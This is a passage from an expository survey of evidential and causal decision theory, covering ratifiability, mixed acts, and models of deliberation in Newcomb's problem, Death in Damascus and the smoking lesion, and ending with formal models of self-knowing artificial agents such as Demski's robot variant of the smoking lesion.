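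Both conditions hold only when the probability of the lesion is one half, which makes shooting and refraining worth 0 each. Joyce concludes that Mary may do either, and that Egan is wrong to claim that CDT requires her to shoot and that only refraining is rational.

How likely she is to shoot at that point depends on what she holds fixed while she deliberates. If she holds fixed her probability of having the lesion given each act, she ends up 60% likely to shoot. This suits someone who thinks the lesion doesn't limit her choice, so that if she is more inclined to shoot than most people, this is true with or without the lesion. If she instead holds fixed the rates at which people with and without the lesion shoot, 70% and 10%, she ends up 40% likely to shoot. Joyce prefers this approach because it treats her act as partly an effect of the lesion, but he has no principled argument against the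 other.

In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many of these cases the proposal of Arntzenius and David Wallace depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's proposal.

Joyce's answer will still disappoint anyone who shares Egan's intuition that shooting is irrational. If Mary breaks the tie by deciding to shoot, she should now think it 75% likely that she will miss if she has kept her probabilities of the lesion given each act, or 87.5% likely if she has instead kept the figures for how often people shoot. Joyce can reply that refraining would have given her a corresponding reason to wish she had shot. But missing would be a disaster for Mary, while losing the opportunity would leave her no worse off than before, and this asymmetry may explain much of the intuition.

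### With a coin, and without one

A chance device would greatly help the man in Damascus if Death could foresee the odds but not the result. Suppose the device sends him to Aleppo with a probability of 0.449, and the probability that Death is in Aleppo is the average of 99% and 1%, weighted by the device's odds. This weighting is one of the two conditions Halpern needed to prove that a ratifiable act exists. Death is then in Aleppo with a probability of 0.45, whatever the device's result. Each city has an expected value of 4.5, so the man has no reason to overrule the device. He survives about half the time, compared with one time in a hundred without the device.

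An evidential agent would want the device too, but would set it slightly differently. Fleeing with probability f has an evidential value of:

V(f) = f × (9 − 10p) + (1 − f) × 10p = 0.1 + 18.6f − 19.6f²

This is highest when f is about 0.474, which happens to be Khan's figure for the causal agent. That setting is worth about 4.51, compared with 4.5 for the causal agent's. But it is not ratifiable, because it slightly raises the chance that Death is in Aleppo, to 47.5%, and the man would then do better to stay. If both theories require a ratifiable choice, both lead to 0.449, and the evidential agent gives up only about a hundredth of a unit.

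The same calculation for Murder Lesion gives a larger gap. Suppose Mary has a device that fires the gun with a probability she sets, and that her probability of having the lesion rises linearly with that setting, from 12.5% at 0 to 75% at 1.

| Problem | EDT without a device | EDT with a device | Only ratifiable choice with a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Stay | Flee with probability 0.474, worth 4.51 | Flee with probability 0.449, worth 4.5 |
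| Murder Lesion | Refrain | Shoot with probability 0.3, worth 1.125 | Shoot with probability 0.6, worth 0 |

The ratifiable choice leaves Mary no better off than refraining. An evidential agent who adds the ratifiability requirement therefore agrees with CDT, but gives up an available option that it values more. A convinced evidentialist has little apparent reason to accept that.

If the device is unrelated to the lesion, as Joyce assumes, shooting is worth 4 whatever the setting, and no mixture is ratifiable. Strangely, an evidential Mary then won't shoot directly, which she values at −5, but she values a device with a 99% chance of shooting at 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. Presumably it takes nerve to set the device so high, so the setting would be evidence of the lesion after all. Joyce adds that people can often go back on what a chance device selects.

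Harper's remedy of randomising also fails if Death can act against it. Armendt mentions a variant by the philosopher Paul Weirich in which Death knows when a man has tossed a coin and finds him wherever he is. Armendt thinks that ruling out randomising in this way imposes a special restriction on the agent, but he also warns against solving a problem by adding options that it did not include.

If the agent cannot randomise, a rule that requires a ratifiable choice selects nothing in either problem. Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, objects that ratifiability rules "often fall silent" in the cases they are meant to handle. In his example, you can open a black box or a white box, both filled by an almost perfect predictor. If it expected you to open the black box, it put $2 there and $1,000,000 in the white one. If it expected you to open the white box, it put $1 there and $1,000 in the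 black one. Whichever box you choose, the other almost certainly holds far more.

EDT favours the black box, since $2 is better than $1. Schwarz finds this as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because you know as you reach for the black box that the white one contains a million dollars. He grants that this argument won't persuade anyone who is happy to take one box.

If the agent then falls back on its original rule, the disagreement returns. An evidential agent stays in Damascus and, in Mary's case, refrains from shooting. On Joyce's account a causal agent may do the same, but may also flee or shoot. So watching one man stay in Damascus would not reveal which rule he followed. Watching many men would help, because evidential agents would all stay. Joyce expects causal agents to behave as if they were randomising, so about 45% of them would flee to Aleppo.

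Even when several acts are ratifiable, adding the requirement to both theories doesn't guarantee agreement, as the Nice Demon problem showed.

Schwarz suggests that an agent may have a ratifiable option in these problems even without a coin. If an agent's options are strictly its decisions, which are states of mind, then being undecided in a particular way can also be an option, and such states work like mixtures. In the two-box example, the ratifiable option is a state of leaning about 99.9% towards the white box, in which each box is worth about $999 by the agent's causal estimate. Schwarz finds this result attractive but is not fully convinced, since one can still ask what the agent should do if the predictor severely punishes indecision.

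A further difficulty arises if the predictor forecasts the final act rather than the state of mind. A man who is 44.9% inclined to flee will still end up in one of the two cities, and Death will be there 99 times in 100. While undecided, he assigns each city a value of 4.5, but once he learns where he is going he will expect 0.1 if he is staying or −0.9 if he is fleeing. If he flees, an evidentialist will say that he might as well have stayed and saved the fare. A causal theorist will answer that Death's destination was settled weeks ago, and that the other city would have been better.

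EDT avoids the instability only as long as its conditional probabilities do not change. A man who is sure that he will stay, and still thinks Death would be in Aleppo if he went there, has nothing to regret. Arntzenius points out that this changes if deliberation can alter the conditional probabilities, which is what Jeffrey and Eells relied on to answer Newcomb's problem. After deciding to stay, an evidential agent who adopts Jeffrey's test compares 0.1 for staying with 8.9 for fleeing, so his choice is as unstable as the causal agent's. Full self-knowledge of the kind Eells describes would give both agents the same fixed value of p, and so the same choice. But any value of p leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whereas in Damascus the man stays or flees depending on whether p is above or below 0.45, and screening off alone does not determine which.

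## Deliberation as a process, 1982–2023

Eells and Jeffrey described an agent at the end of deliberation, whose act no longer gives it any news about the states. Neither showed that deliberation will bring an agent to that point if it starts out with a strong correlation between its acts and the states. Huttegger lists some of the questions they left open, including whether the beliefs and desires in the metatickle are the ones the agent began with or ones it forms along the way, and what limits there are on the final beliefs. Answering them requires a model of deliberation, with rules for how the agent's state of mind changes over time. Brian Skyrms began to build one in 1982, and philosophers were still revising it in 2023.

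Skyrms uses a feedback loop to explain how thinking alone could change a player's beliefs about a box. The loop starts from her act probabilities, which are her own probabilities for what she will choose. If she thinks she will probably take one box, she also thinks the million is probably there. That belief affects the expected utilities, and since she knows which rule she follows, she can infer something from them about what she will choose. She then adjusts her act probabilities and repeats the process.

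Some idealizations leave no room for an agent to learn from its own deliberation. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, which shares Harper's view that a choice should be ratifiable, assumes that the agent knows all a priori truths, so it learns nothing new by calculating an expected utility. Some philosophers also deny that people can assign probabilities to acts they are still deliberating about. Every model in this section needs such probabilities, but Huttegger sets the dispute aside.

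### Skyrms's rule and the stall

Let x be the player's probability that she will take both boxes. Under Skyrms's rule, x rises while taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, falls while taking one box does, and stays the same while the two are equal. This is because the player treats each act's current expected utility as her best estimate of its final one, so she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act looks better. The rule gives the direction of change in x but not its speed.

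An evidential player's expected utility is evidential value, so the outcome depends on how her two conditional probabilities for the million change as she deliberates. If they stay at 90% given one box and 10% given two, one box remains ahead by $799,000 and x, her probability of taking both boxes, falls to zero. A causal player who follows the corresponding rule ends up taking both boxes. Adding deliberation to EDT therefore makes the rules agree only if deliberation also weakens the correlation.

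Skyrms took his account of how the correlation weakens from Eells and Jeffrey, who both thought deliberation ends in near certainty. Eells later wrote that at the moment of choice the act probability would be "either very close to 1 or very close to 0". Skyrms therefore assumed that the gap between the two conditional probabilities depends continuously on the act probability x and shrinks to zero as x approaches 0 or 1. A player who is sure what she will do already knows her own mind, so she learns nothing more about it from acting.

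Suppose, for example, that the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), chosen so that it is 0.8 when the player is evenly undecided and zero when she is certain.

| Probability of taking both boxes, x | Gap | Lead of one box over two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | $799,000 |
| 10% | 0.288 | $287,000 |
| 1% | 0.0317 | $30,680 |
| 0.1% | 0.0032 | $2,197 |
| 0.031% | 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01% | 0.0003 | −$680 |

An undecided player starts in the top row. Taking one box looks much better to her, so x, her probability of taking both, falls. The surer she becomes that she will take one box, the less evidence her choice gives her about the million, and the advantage of taking one box shrinks. At x = 0.031% the two acts are equally good, and she stops there, about 99.97% sure of taking one box. If she became any surer, the correlation would be too weak to outweigh the extra thousand dollars, and x would rise again.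 She therefore never fully makes up her mind. In Skyrms's words, which Huttegger quotes, she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Another turning point is near certainty. If she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will take both boxes, the gap is so small that taking both comes out ahead, and she becomes certain that she will. If she starts out any less sure, x falls back to the stall. An evidential player in this model therefore takes both boxes only if she was practically certain that she would before she began to deliberate.

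The player stalls where the gap equals c/(a − b), the threshold at which a residual correlation is just strong enough to make EDT forgo a sure gain. Smokers also stall, and if the gap has the same shape for them, Ruth, whose correlation starts at 0.6 and whose threshold is 0.1, stalls at a 4.4% probability of smoking. She ends up certain to smoke only if she begins more than 95.6% sure that she will. Leo, whose stakes are higher, stalls at 0.4%.

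*Dynamic Deliberation* suggests treating a stalled agent's state as a default mixed act, the best estimate of what she would do if forced to choose at that moment. On this reading, the player is about 3,200 times as likely to take one box as to take both. Huttegger claims only that both acts are arguably permissible at the stall, but even that conflicts with CDT, which forbids taking one box.

Schwarz defends indecision as the right attitude in problems where choosing either box makes the other look better. His defence doesn't help much in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better in every state and a causal agent never hesitates.

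### An urgency to act

Eells replied to Skyrms in 1984. As Sobel describes it, Eells's agent works out the value of each act, inclines tentatively towards one, recalculates the values in the light of that inclination, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells held that this process would eventually make acts and states probabilistically independent wherever the agent thinks they are causally independent. To deal with the stall, he kept Skyrms's assumption about how the correlation vanishes but dropped Skyrms's rule for how the act probability moves. His agent also feels some urgency to act, and the more it wants to reach a decision, the more it avoids indecision late in deliberation. Eells argued that such an evidential agent ends up taking both boxes.

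Huttegger objects that Eells's reply is a new decision theory. An agent's utilities for the outcomes do not express whether it rushes or procrastinates, so two players with the same beliefs and the same desire for money could deliberate differently because one is impatient. The tickle defence was meant to reach the causal choice while changing EDT as little as possible, and Eells's reply changes it a good deal. Khan agrees with Huttegger.

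Huttegger adds in a note that urgency might just as well lead to one box. One possible reason is that the stalled player in the example above is already 99.97% inclined to take one box, so that is the closest decision if she only wants to stop dithering. To reach two boxes by small steps, she would have to pass back through even odds, where the expected value of taking one box is $799,000 higher.

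She could get there by a jump, however, and Khan classes Eells's model as discontinuous. Suppose a player always jumps to full confidence in whichever act currently looks better. Starting undecided, she jumps to one box. By Skyrms's assumption the correlation is then gone, so two boxes looks better and she jumps to that. The correlation is still gone, so she stays. This produces the choice Eells wanted, but only because she treats her first estimate as final when she has every reason to expect it to change, and it is hard to see how that follows from EDT.

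### Letting the correlation fade by itself

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule but rejects the assumption about the correlation. Eells thought the correlation disappears by the end of deliberation. Skyrms equated the end of deliberation with certainty about the act, but an agent can finish deliberating and still be undecided, for example between two equally good acts. Eells's idea rules out an agent who, like the stalled player, finishes deliberating and still regards her act as evidence.

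So Huttegger treats the two conditional probabilities as quantities that change in their own right. In his independence dynamics, the lower one rises, the higher one falls, and once they are equal they stay equal. This represents an agent who learns about her own inclinations as she thinks, whether or not she is becoming surer of what she will do. He calls the set of belief states in which the two probabilities are equal the Eells-Jeffrey manifold, which we can more plainly call the independent beliefs.

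In Huttegger's model, an undecided player with the usual 90% and 10% starts out as she does in Skyrms's. Taking one box looks far better, so x, her probability of taking both, falls while the gap between the two percentages closes. When the gap reaches 0.001, the acts are equally good. In Skyrms's model she would stop there, because his model treats equal values as a sign that she has nothing more to learn. In Huttegger's model the gap keeps closing, taking both becomes the better act, and x rises until she is certain of taking both.

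He asks why a rational deliberator would stop thinking just because two acts look equally good for the moment, when she still believes that her act is evidence about the money. His objection seems right. Even if she did pause, any further weakening of the correlation would make taking two boxes look better, and she would start deliberating again.

Huttegger first assumes that the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1. The player's state of mind is then a point in a square, with x along one side and the probability of the million given two boxes along the other. Every path ends at the point where she is sure to take both boxes and thinks it 50% likely that the million is there. The 50% figure results from the assumption. If the two probabilities can vary separately, the square becomes a cube, and every path still ends in taking both boxes, but the player's final belief about the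 million depends on further details. One natural addition is that a player who is sure to take both boxes comes to think the opaque box is empty whatever she does.

There are exceptions at the edges of the cube. Under many versions of Skyrms's rule, a player who starts out certain that she will take one box stays certain. A player who starts out certain that the predictor never errs is also on an edge, and Skyrms's rule by itself leads her to take one box. To leave that edge, she would have to give some probability to an error she had ruled out, and Skyrms showed with the Nice Demon that an agent who does this is open to a Dutch book. So Huttegger's result covers a predictor who is right 99.99% of the time, but it is doubtful that it covers an infallible one.

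Huttegger's model also assumes what critics of the tickle defence doubted, that the correlation fades during deliberation. He doesn't derive this from anything more basic, but argues that one should expect it if one thinks that deliberation generates information and that the agent's beliefs and desires eventually capture everything her act could reveal. He does show that Skyrms's obstacle came from tying the correlation to the act probability.

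### How long the player has to think

Huttegger's result is about where deliberation ends, and his argument depends only on the directions of movement. The speeds matter to anyone who can't deliberate forever. Suppose the player thinks in rounds, at speeds invented for this example. In each round, the odds on the leading act double for every $200,000 of its lead, and then the gap halves.

| Rounds completed | Gap | Act ahead, and by how much | Probability of taking both boxes |
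|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | One box, $799,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4 | One box, $399,000 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.1 | One box, $99,000 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.0008 | Both boxes, $219 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | Both boxes, $1,000 | 11% |
| 1,600 | almost 0 | Both boxes, $1,000 | 50% |
| 2,600 | almost 0 | Both boxes, $1,000 | 97% |

After ten rounds the correlation has practically gone, and taking two boxes is the better act by the player's own estimate. But her odds are still nearly 250 to 1 in favour of taking one box, and she needs another 1,590 rounds to get back to where she started. The return is slow because a difference of only a thousand dollars pulls her back, whereas differences of hundreds of thousands pushed her towards one box. The total of 1,600 rounds depends on the stakes and not on how quickly her odds respond, because a quicker response enlarges the initial swing in the same proportion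 as it speeds up the return. If their gaps also halve each round, Ruth is back to even odds after 12 rounds and Leo after 128.

Huttegger is comparing the best versions of the two theories, so he thinks unlimited deliberation is the right setting. He notes that Armendt lets a rational agent stop deliberating when costs or other constraints require it. An evidential player who has to stop after a hundred rounds will almost certainly take one box if she acts on her act probabilities. If she instead recalculates the values at that point and ignores which way she is leaning, she will take both. Skyrms's rule doesn't determine which she should do. Eells introduced an urgency to act so that his agent would take both boxes, but the same urgency could make an agent who acts on her act probabilities take one.

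Huttegger points out that the player can end up taking both boxes while still regarding her act as slight evidence of the prediction, if the gap falls far enough for x to reverse direction. Whether x reverses depends on how strongly the correlation fades compared with how quickly she moves towards taking one box.

### Acting with integrity

Huttegger does not claim that the correlation always fades. Deliberation that goes in circles may produce no new information, and the agent may be unable to learn some of what the predictor knows about her.

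Huttegger says the agents for whom the reconciliation does work act with integrity, meaning that their choices rest purely on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they regard as the correct standard. Suppose an agent knows all her credences and utilities, uses EDT because she thinks it is correct, and still believes that her act is evidence about the box. She must then think that something else affects what she does, so she does not see herself as acting with integrity. He describes her as being of two minds, one that is transparent to her and follows her decision theory, and another made up of hidden influences that she can only observe from outside.

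This claim is weaker than Ramsey's, which is that an agent's present act is never evidence for her about the past. Huttegger allows that it can be, and says the agent is then somewhere between a chooser and an investigator who treats her own act as one more piece of evidence. He regards acting with integrity as the most natural setting for decision theory, and concludes that EDT and CDT conflict in Newcomb's problem only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

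Newcomb's problem asks the player to believe that the predictor is right 9 times in 10 whichever choice people make. Inside that boundary, a player with integrity can't believe this about herself. She now thinks the million is equally likely to be there whether she takes one box or two, so the predictor can't be 90% likely to be right about her in both cases. She can still think that the predictor has foreseen her choice of two boxes. But she has to regard its success with one-boxers as irrelevant to what would happen if she took one box, and a committed one-boxer will say that she has stopped believing the story.

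Integrity also fails in ordinary ways. The subject in Schwarz's pill experiment may lack it, and a smoker who has broken many resolutions has good evidence that his beliefs and desires don't fully determine what he does. Huttegger doesn't quite say that decision theory has little guidance for them, but that conclusion seems harsh.

Huttegger adds that CDT doesn't remove the discomfort, because a causal agent who knows her beliefs and desires may also find that her act is still evidence, and so believe that something besides her reasons is at work. She takes both boxes anyway, because she uses unconditional probabilities, but in his view she may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons. This needn't trouble a causalist. CDT is supposed to evaluate the agent's options, and those are the same whether or not something hidden will affect which one she takes.

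### Khan's plane of indifference

In Newcomb's problem any independent belief leads to taking both boxes, so it doesn't matter which such belief the player reaches. In a paper presented at a conference in Oxford in June 2023, shortly before Huttegger's appeared in print, Khan applied his model to Death in Damascus, where it does matter. If Death's appointment is in Damascus, staying is worth 0 and fleeing 9. If it is elsewhere, staying is worth 10 and fleeing −1.

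The man's state of mind is again a point in a cube, whose three coordinates are his probability of fleeing, the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that he stays, and the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that he flees. Khan looks for all the states in which his two acts have the same evidential value. These states form a plane, which she calls the plane of indifference. By Skyrms's rule, his probability of fleeing doesn't change there.

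Let a and b be the values of the good and bad outcomes and c the sure gain in Newcomb's problem or the cost of the journey in Damascus. The plane for Newcomb's problem is:

P(million | one box) − P(million | two boxes) = c/(a − b)

The plane for Death in Damascus is:

P(Aleppo | stay) + P(Aleppo | flee) = (a − b − c)/(a − b)

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent prefers one box only if the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001. Beliefs for which the difference is exactly 0.001 form the plane of indifference. Independent beliefs, for which the difference is 0, form a parallel plane that lies wholly on the side where taking both boxes is better. A player who reaches an independent belief will therefore take both boxes, however she got there, and her position on the plane affects only how much money she expects to find. If the transparent box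 were empty, the two planes would coincide and she would be indifferent, as a causal agent would be.

In Damascus the right-hand side is 0.9, and because the formula contains a sum instead of a difference, the plane of indifference crosses the independent beliefs at a right angle. It meets them where Death is 45% likely to be in Aleppo whatever the man does. If he reaches an independent belief with a higher probability than that, he should stay, and if he reaches one with a lower probability, he should flee.

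Huttegger's assumptions don't settle how the two conditional probabilities come together, and Khan suggests what she calls the shortest-path version. On this version they should meet halfway, because both reflect the same facts about how reliable Death's appointment book is and neither should count for more. One then rises by exactly as much as the other falls, so their sum never changes and the man can never cross the plane of indifference.

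If the book is right 99% of the time, the man starts with a 1% probability that Death is in Aleppo if he stays and a 99% probability if he flees. These add up to 1, which is above 0.9, so he ends up certain to stay, with a 50% probability that Death is in Aleppo. If the book were right about 99% of those who stay but only 80% of those who flee, the sum would be 0.81 and he would end up certain to flee. If the two probabilities add up to exactly 0.9, his probability of staying never changes.

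Since the difference between the two evidential values depends only on that sum, deliberation doesn't change it. Staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9 at the start, and they are worth 5 and 4 at the end, so staying leads by 1 throughout. Under the shortest-path version, then, the deliberating evidential agent always does what an evidential agent who hadn't deliberated would have done. Self-knowledge reverses the evidential choice in Newcomb's problem, but here it only raises the man's estimate of his chance of surviving to one half, although nothing he has thought about makes Death's book any less reliable. Similarly, the man in the Popcorn Problem lost the correlation only by coming to believe in popcorn that probably wasn't there.

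### Which independent belief?

The man's two probabilities could become equal in other ways, with different results. The table shows three ways this could happen if he starts from 1% and 99%.

| How the probabilities meet | Final probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 50% | 5 | 4 | Stays |
| The 1% rises to 99% | 99% | 9.9 | −0.9 | Stays |
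| The 99% falls to 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 8.9 | Flees |

Khan mentions the second route and rejects it, because there seems to be no reason to trust one starting figure over the other. That is fair for an agent who has learned nothing in particular, but in Eells's defence the agent does learn something. When Leo noticed his craving, his probabilities of having the lesion went from 82% and 18% to 90% each, rather than to something in between. Both would have gone to 10% if he had found no craving. Strictly, this breaks Huttegger's rule that the higher probability falls, though Huttegger says in a note that his results need the rule to hold only approximately. The exception would be harmless in Newcomb's problem, because 90% and 10% both lead to taking two boxes.

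Suppose the man in Damascus discovers that he has the sort of mind that Death's book lists under Damascus. The probability that Death is in Aleppo is then about 1% whether he goes or stays, so he rides to Aleppo. But then that sort of mind doesn't lead people to stay in Damascus, or at least not once they know they have it. If he finds that his mind is the sort listed under Aleppo, he stays, and the same problem arises. A trait can screen off the act from the appointment only if people who discover it in themselves still tend to do what it predicts. Ruth's craving meets this condition, since noticing that she wants a cigarette gives her no reason to go without one, but the man's discovery gives him a reason to do the opposite of what his trait predicts. So it is hard to say what he could learn about himself that would work as Leo's craving does, and this seems a deeper problem for the tickle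 defence than the choice of route.

Khan also asks whether the evidential agent could end up agreeing with a causal one. A causal agent who doesn't deliberate changes his mind whenever he leans towards either city, whereas the deliberating evidential agent usually ends up decided. So she compares him with Joyce's causal agent, who settles at the one act probability that makes both cities equally good. For the evidential agent to settle there too, his beliefs must reach independence at a point that lies on the plane of indifference and has exactly that act probability. On the shortest path this happens only if he begins with that act probability and with beliefs already on the plane, in which case deliberation has done nothing. On other paths the two processes would need precisely matched speeds. Khan calls this kind of agreement forced.

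The causal agent's resting point is the 0.449 probability of fleeing calculated earlier, not the 0.474 that Khan gives. Her figure may come from scoring a man who fled and died 0 instead of −1. That would make it nearly right, because the cities would then be equally good when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 9/19, or 0.474. The correction doesn't affect her argument, which requires only that there is a single such point and that the evidential agent has no particular reason to arrive at it.

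### When the route matters

Khan proposes a general test for problems with two acts and two states. The details of deliberation matter if the plane of indifference meets the independent beliefs, and otherwise they don't. This amounts to checking whether one act is better in every state, as taking both boxes is. If it is, the plane misses the independent beliefs, because with independent beliefs the two acts can be equally good only if each is better in some state. If neither act is better in every state, the plane meets them. The planes don't have to be parallel. They aren't in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Schwarz's prison terms, and the prisoner still confesses however his beliefs become independent.

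| Problem | When the two acts have equal evidential value | Where this meets the independent beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | P(million, one box) − P(million, two boxes) = 0.001 | Nowhere |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7 × P(partner silent, silence) − 5 × P(partner silent, confessing) = 3 | Nowhere |
| Death in Damascus | P(Aleppo, stay) + P(Aleppo, flee) = 0.9 | 45% |
| Murder Lesion | P(lesion, shoot) = 0.5 | 50% |
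| Popcorn Problem | 20 × P(popcorn, go) + P(popcorn, stay) = 10 | 47.6% |

In the middle column, P(million, one box) means the probability of the million given that the player takes one box, and likewise for the others.

This bears out Sobel's suspicion, stated in 1986, that Eells would have given up on tickles long before if he hadn't concentrated on problems where one act is better in every state. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) also argues that even ideal evidential and causal agents would act differently in some problems where no act is better in every state.

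Khan lists Murder Lesion, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, among the problems similar to Death in Damascus. With Joyce's payoffs, the problem doesn't fit Khan's general formula, because refraining is worth 0 whether or not Mary has the lesion. The plane of indifference then meets the independent beliefs at a slant, and the shortest path to them can cross it. Mary begins with a 75% probability of having the lesion if she shoots and 12.5% if she refrains, so as an evidential agent she prefers to refrain. If the two figures meet halfway, they pass 50% and 37.5%, where she is indifferent, and end at 43.75%, where shooting is worth 1.25. She ends up certain to shoot, which Egan thought irrational, while Joyce's causal Mary ends up indifferent.

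Part of the disagreement that Khan finds may come from a difference between the agents rather than between their decision rules. Her evidential agent loses the correlation between his act and Death's whereabouts as he deliberates. Joyce's causal agent keeps it, so his beliefs about where Death is keep changing with his act probability. Huttegger remarks that a sophisticated causal agent has metatickles too, but leaves open whether causal deliberation also leads to independent beliefs. If it did, the two agents would agree in the Damascus case as long as they reached the same independent belief. They might reach different ones, since each would be guided by a different calculation during deliberation.

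There seems to be no published reply to either paper so far. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) uses the link between act probabilities and states to defend CDT against a dilemma that Adam Elga posed for it in a deterministic world. Fusco argues that the dependence of the agent's beliefs on its decision follows naturally from CDT's own formula and the usual way of updating on uncertain evidence. On this view, a process of deliberation that removed the dependence would not obviously be an improvement.

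## Formal models of self-knowing artificial agents, 2014–2018

The philosophers disagreed partly about how well people can know their own minds. The matter looks simpler for a computer program, which could in principle read its own utility function. Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, gives this as a reason to distrust the smoking lesion as an objection to EDT. An artificial agent would know whether it valued smoking, and if it updated on that knowledge it would smoke, as Ruth does once she takes her craving into account. Fallenstein then describes a problem in which such knowledge doesn't help an evidential agent.

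Over the next few years, a small group of researchers tried to work out which kinds of self-knowledge make EDT and CDT agree. Many of them were connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. They needed models in which the world contains information about the agent. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that most AI research places the agent outside its environment, which contains no information about it. This is accurate for a chess program but not for a program whose source code a rival can read, since the rival could predict its behaviour much better than people predict one another's. Their model therefore includes a hidden state, which holds facts about the agent that the agent can't see and can influence both what the agent does and what happens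 to it.

### When the agent sees every cause of its decision

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In 2017 the researcher Abram Demski claimed that if an agent's situation is drawn as a causal graph, evidential and causal decision theory can lead to different choices only when the agent does not observe some direct cause of its decision.

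The proof is short for a simple graph. Let X stand for all the direct causes of the act A, and suppose that X also influences a state S, which the act does not affect. A causal graph allows one to write the joint probability as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(x, a, s) = P(x) × P(a | x) × P(s | x)

CDT treats the act as if someone had reached in from outside and set it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is do(a), and it deletes every arrow into A, so the factor P(a | x) disappears. For an agent that observes x, this leaves:

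P(s | x, do(a)) = P(s | x)

EDT keeps the arrows and conditions on the act in the ordinary way:

P(s | x, a) = [P(x) × P(a | x) × P(s | x)] / [P(x) × P(a | x)] = P(s | x)

The two rules therefore use the same probabilities. The only requirement is that P(a | x) is above zero, since otherwise the division is undefined.

If the agent does not observe X, EDT averages P(s | x) with weights P(x | a), while CDT uses weights P(x). The results can differ only if the act is evidence about its own hidden causes.

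This is Eells's defence in a more general form. Leo's craving is the only direct cause of his smoking, so observing it is enough. A lesion that also weakened his resolve would be a second direct cause that he couldn't observe. For Newcomb's problem, researchers usually add a variable for the result of the agent's own decision procedure, which influences both the act and the prediction. The agent can't observe that result while the procedure is still running.

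Whether a hidden cause exists depends partly on how someone draws the graph. Everitt and colleagues show that one can replace any of their models with another that has only one possible hidden state, without changing the probabilities of the agent's acts and observations. An evidential agent that updates on its next act chooses as before, because it uses only those probabilities. A causal agent may change its choice, because in the new model it agrees with the evidential one. The probabilities alone therefore don't settle whether the two rules conflict. Everitt and colleagues call it an open question how to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

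### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski still wanted a good case for CDT, but he didn't think the smoking lesion was one. Even setting aside the tickle defence, the story has an internal problem. People with the lesion are supposed to smoke more than others, but if everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes and the correlation disappears. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) and recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

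Demski's repaired version is *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a steelman being the strongest version of an argument. Its agents are robots with two separate parts. One part holds beliefs about the world, and the other uses those beliefs and the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each act. The first part has no access to the utility function or the calculation, so a robot acts on its desires without knowing what they are.

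Half the robots love smoking and gain 10 from it. The others lose 1 if they smoke, the cost of getting something to smoke. A hunter has a list of serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. The robots know all this, but none knows its own type.

| | Hunter destroys the robot | Hunter spares the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
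| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Demski also supposes that each robot very occasionally acts at random, which AI researchers call exploration. This keeps both acts possible, so the conditional probabilities are always defined.

Take a million robots of each type and suppose that exploration makes one in a thousand smoke. If no robot smoked for any other reason, smokers and abstainers would face the same 50% chance of destruction, and an evidential smoke-lover would happily smoke. If every smoke-lover smoked, smoking would be an almost certain sign of destruction, worth about −90 against about 0 for abstaining, and the smoke-lovers would stop. The balance lies in between, at 1,500 smoke-lovers smoking for every 1,000 other robots. A smoker then has a 60% chance of destruction and an abstainer a 50% chance, so for a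 smoke-lover:

V(smoke) = 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50

V(abstain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

The remaining gap of 0.1 is exactly the threshold for a sure gain of 10 and a stake of 100. Like the player who stalled in Skyrms's model, the evidential smoke-lovers end up where the correlation is just strong enough to deter them. About 998 in every thousand abstain, while all causal smoke-lovers smoke. Those who abstain give up a pleasure that would have done them no harm, since the hunter's list is already complete.

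The example works only if the robots know very little about themselves. Demski admits that they are badly designed, but he doesn't think the design is unrealistic as an extrapolation of current AI systems, or a particularly bad model of how little people know about their own values. If the robots could observe their own calculations, each would learn its type, and the evidential ones would smoke too.

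### The same ignorance turned against CDT

In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein kept the robots' ignorance and changed the payoffs. These robots don't care whether they live or die. A smoke-lover enjoys smoking but becomes terribly ill afterwards if it survives, so smoking is worth 10 to it if the hunter destroys it and −90 if not. Smoking is worth −100 to every other robot, and abstaining is worth 0 to all robots. The hunter still destroys all and only the smoke-lovers.

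A smoke-lover should smoke, because it is going to die and will never be ill. But a causal smoke-lover doesn't know its type, and it holds its probability of being a smoke-lover at 50% whatever it does:

U(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

So it abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that a robot of the other type would never choose to smoke, so smoking would show that it is a smoke-lover. That makes smoking worth about 10, and it smokes. The evidential agent does better here because it treats its act as evidence about a hidden cause.

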